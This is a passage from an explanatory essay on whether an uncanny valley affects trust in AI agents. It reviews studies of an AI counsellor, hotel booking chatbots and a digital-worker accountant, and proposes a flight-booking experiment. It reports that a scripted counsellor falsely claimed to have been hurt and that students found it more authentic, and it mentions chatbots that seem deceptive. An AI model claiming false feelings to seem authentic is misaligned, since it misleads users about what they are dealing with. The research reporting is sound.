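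Jang and colleagues tested whether the reaction changes direction as a machine claims deeper feelings. They gave 193 Korean students a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor. Some students heard about a painful experience as an impersonal fact, others heard it as something that a person had told the counsellor, and the rest heard it as the counsellor's own experience, with its own hurt feelings. In a separate check with 41 adults, the feeling that people attributed to the counsellor rose at each step, from 3.24 to 3.78 to 4.34. The main experiment also varied whether the counsellor appeared as a faceless device or in a photograph of a woman. The table shows how close the students felt to it, on a seven-point scale:

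| Counsellor's appearance | Impersonal fact | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

With the faceless device, closeness rose and then fell, forming a peak. Showing a valley would require at least one more level, at which closeness recovered. The researchers didn't measure eeriness, so the fall could also reflect disbelief or boredom. With the photograph, closeness rose throughout.

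The peak is somewhat uncertain. It depends on the group that heard about someone else's experience from the faceless device, and the researchers removed 21 people from that group after an unusual burst of responses. They had good reason to be suspicious, but they had not preregistered their analysis.

The results for the photograph also show why comfort is a poor guide to trust. Students who saw the photograph rated the counsellor as more authentic when its script included a false claim that it had been hurt than when the script included no such claim.

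### Whether eeriness reduces trust

Alipour and colleagues' review is the broadest summary of how eeriness affects trust. Of its 53 studies, 41 tested the link. Seventeen found that eeriness directly reduced trust or something close to it, such as willingness to use the agent. Twenty-four found that the effect depended on other factors or worked through them, and ten found no effect. Some studies belong to more than one group. These counts don't show how large the effect is, and the reviewers accepted each study's conclusion as reported.

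Mathur and Reichling's trust game provides the strongest evidence of a direct effect. Participants saw a robot's face and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to it. The amounts followed much the same curve as liking, and participants entrusted less to faces in the valley. But they saw only a photograph, and eeriness probably matters less once people have seen an agent work.

Several of the reviewed studies suggest that people's responses to a machine depend on more than how eerie it looks. In an experiment by Dai and MacDorman, 441 people consulted a virtual doctor at one of five levels of realism. A computer-animated version seemed the eeriest beforehand, but eeriness had no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the doctor's advice, while a warm bedside manner did. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five robots and found that an almost-human appearance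 reduced trust less when the robot was a tutor than when it was a hotel clerk. Paetzel and Castellano had 48 people play a guessing game with a robot whose face was designed to be uncanny. Discomfort fell after the robot introduced itself, and people thought it more competent after playing.

However, Grazzini and colleagues found that emphasising the competence of very humanlike robots made customers more disappointed when the robots fell short of expectations.

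Hardly any of this research resembles letting a program make a booking. In 46 of the 53 studies, researchers only asked people about their trust or intentions. None of the 53 measured trust by how people behaved while dealing with an agent in real time.

A survey of 340 British adults who had used chatbots to book hotels comes closer to the traveller's situation. Texas A&M University's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can ‘creep out’ customers* describes the survey, by Babak Taheri and colleagues. Inaccurate answers were the strongest predictor of how creepy customers found a chatbot, with an effect more than four times that of seeming deceptive. Failures were also more unsettling when the chatbot sounded more human. Unsettled customers were less willing to continue and more likely to delay or abandon a booking.

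In the same survey, when a chatbot identified itself as an AI at the start, customers reported less discomfort with inaccurate answers but more with signs of dishonesty. They apparently blamed the inaccurate answers on the technology's limits rather than an attempt to deceive them. Disclosure might therefore help a company whose chatbot makes honest mistakes but hurt one whose chatbot seems evasive. The survey can't establish cause and effect, though, since customers who abandoned a booking for other reasons may remember the chatbot as creepier than it seemed at the time.

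Much of the discomfort in this survey seems justified. A customer who gets the wrong room rate from a chatbot has learned something relevant about it, and it is sensible for her to leave whether she calls it creepy or inaccurate. She would learn nothing about prices from a face that looks slightly wrong.

For some jobs, people seem to want a more humanlike agent. In *The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots*, researchers asked Americans to imagine they had lost $60,000 on shares and needed an accountant for their tax return. Participants watched a one-minute video of either a real accountant or a lifelike avatar that introduced itself as a digital worker. On seven-point scales, the 781 people in the main analysis trusted the avatar less than the human (5.18 against 5.58) and were less willing to hire it (4.22 against 4.77). Both differences had an effect size of about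 0.3.

People who found their accountant more humanlike were also more willing to hire it, and this link was more than twice as strong as the one between trust and hiring. But the researchers didn't vary humanlikeness independently, so it may not be the cause. They measured it by asking whether the expert seemed happy, humorous, caring, energetic, lively and authentic, none of which requires skill at preparing tax returns.

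The avatar may have been in Mori's valley, since it looked almost human and people liked it less than a real person. But liking may equally rise steadily with human likeness, which would produce the same result. A third group using a plain text program would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a valley implies that people would prefer the text program to the avatar.

Preferring the human accountant wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because participants knew nothing about the avatar's record and the law regulates human accountants more strictly than avatars. That preference is easier to defend than choosing between two accountants because one seems livelier.

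### Three explanations for unease

Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to violated expectations, which fits the finding that machines with feelings disturb people more than machines that plan. This may also help explain why a humanlike figure seemed eerier when it ran on a simple algorithm, since its appearance leads people to expect more than the program can do. If they are right, the unease should fade as people get used to machines that talk and change what they expect of them.

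Attributing a mind to something can't explain every uncanny reaction. Nobody attributes a mind to a house, yet a strange-looking house can be unsettling. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine kinds of theory with the ratings that 136 people gave to ten classes of images. The results supported an explanation based on how people perceive the arrangement of parts in something familiar. This may be the best explanation for faces, but it is hard to apply to a booking agent that communicates only in text.

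Another explanation is that intelligent machines threaten people's sense of being special. According to Inverse, Stein and Ohler's paper suggested that many cultures see emotional experience as a human privilege, so a machine that appears to share it poses an implicit threat. In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues distinguish such symbolic threats from realistic threats to people's safety or livelihood. They cite a 2015 survey in which about 30% of respondents were concerned about robots replacing the workforce. A travel agent may have good reason to fear booking software because it works, but that would not be a reason to book her own holiday less accurately by hand.

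If machines seem eerie because they threaten human distinctiveness, more advanced machines should seem eerier. Stein and Ohler's results fit this prediction, but in the 2020 experiment the simple algorithm seemed eerier than the advanced one when paired with a humanlike figure.

Uneven ability is the explanation closest to most people's experience of current AI. Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder (2025), in *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency*, argue that people become uncomfortable when a system seems to act and think for itself but fails erratically at simple things. A program that drafts a legal brief and then claims that a horse has six legs does not fit the usual categories of predictable tool and coherent partner. *Parental Acceptance of Children’s Storytelling Robots* describes a similar reaction among parents, who were especially unsettled by unpredictable actions. A robot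 that suddenly starts talking because of a bug may seem to have hidden abilities.

The "Uncanny Valley of Agency" is a conceptual argument, and Manhaes and colleagues present their data as an illustration of it. They had 37 students and staff at an art and design university work with a chatbot whose behavior the researchers could make unpredictable. Average frustration was 15 out of 20, and people who found the chatbot less efficient were much more frustrated (a correlation of −0.85). But frustration is different from eeriness, and the researchers didn't compare chatbots that seemed more or less able to act for themselves. Their study shows that a bad chatbot frustrates people, which would be true whether or not an uncanny valley exists.

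The three explanations lead to different expectations about an agent that becomes more competent while its manner stays the same:

| Explanation | What should happen to unease as competence rises |
|---|---|
| Violated expectations | Little change, because people expect machines to calculate and plan |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | It grows, and continues to grow once the agent surpasses people |
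| Uneven ability | It grows while the agent is impressive but erratic, then fades as the agent becomes reliable |

Uneven ability is the only explanation that predicts a valley. Even then, users would become comfortable again only as the agent became more reliable, so an agent that became more brilliant but stayed erratic would remain unsettling. Their unease would be partly justified, since users can't easily work around unpredictable failures.

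### Separate answers for manner, mind and competence

There is good evidence of an uncanny valley in how people react to robots' faces and bodies, though not for everyone. There is much less evidence of one for humanlike manner in conversation. The survey of hotel customers found that failures were worse when a chatbot sounded human, which is a reason to avoid a humanlike manner that the program can't live up to. It doesn't show that customers would become comfortable again if the chatbot sounded even more human. In the meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang, acceptance of AI was 0.376 lower when it was humanlike, but that estimate comes from only 18 effect sizes and describes a drop, not a recovery.

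In several experiments, people found machines eerier when they thought the machines could feel. None of the experiments described above shows eeriness falling again as people attribute more feeling to the machine, which an uncanny valley would require. The effect also depends on the machine's appearance and doesn't always reduce trust. A developer can avoid most of the problem by not having a booking agent talk as if it has feelings.

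The evidence gives little reason to believe in an uncanny valley for competence. In Li, Lai and Wang's meta-analysis, people were more accepting of AI that they perceived as more capable than humans. But that comparison has only two categories, so it could miss a dip between a mediocre agent and an excellent one.

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary an agent's competence over several levels and keep its manner the same. They could have people book flights with an agent that finds the best one 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99% of the time, in a task where people working alone find it about 80% of the time. Every version would use the same plain interface and wording, with no name, face or voice. Participants would first see the results of 30 bookings and rate the agent's skill, so that the researchers could confirm they noticed the differences. The researchers would also tell participants,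 truthfully, that no airline pays the agent, since they might otherwise suspect a more skilled agent of being better at deceiving them.

Half of the participants would use an agent that failed on the hardest requests. The other half would use an agent with the same success rate that failed on very easy ones. If unease rose and then fell as competence increased in both groups, there would be an uncanny valley for competence itself. If this happened only in the group whose agent failed on easy requests, uneven ability would be the better explanation.

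The experiment would need roughly 230 people in each of the ten groups, or 2,300 in all, to have about an 80% chance of detecting both a fall and a recovery of d = 0.3. That is about the size of the difference between the avatar and the human accountant. Fourteen of the 53 studies in Alipour and colleagues' review had fewer than 50 participants.

Participants would rate how eerie the agent felt, then decide for each booking whether to let it act. They would earn a dollar each time the best flight was booked, so their choices would show whether the unease costs them money. Someone who refuses the 90% agent and books for herself at 80% gives up an average of ten cents a booking. If people found the 90% agent eerier than the 80% one and also delegated to it less, the valley would be real and would be reducing their earnings.
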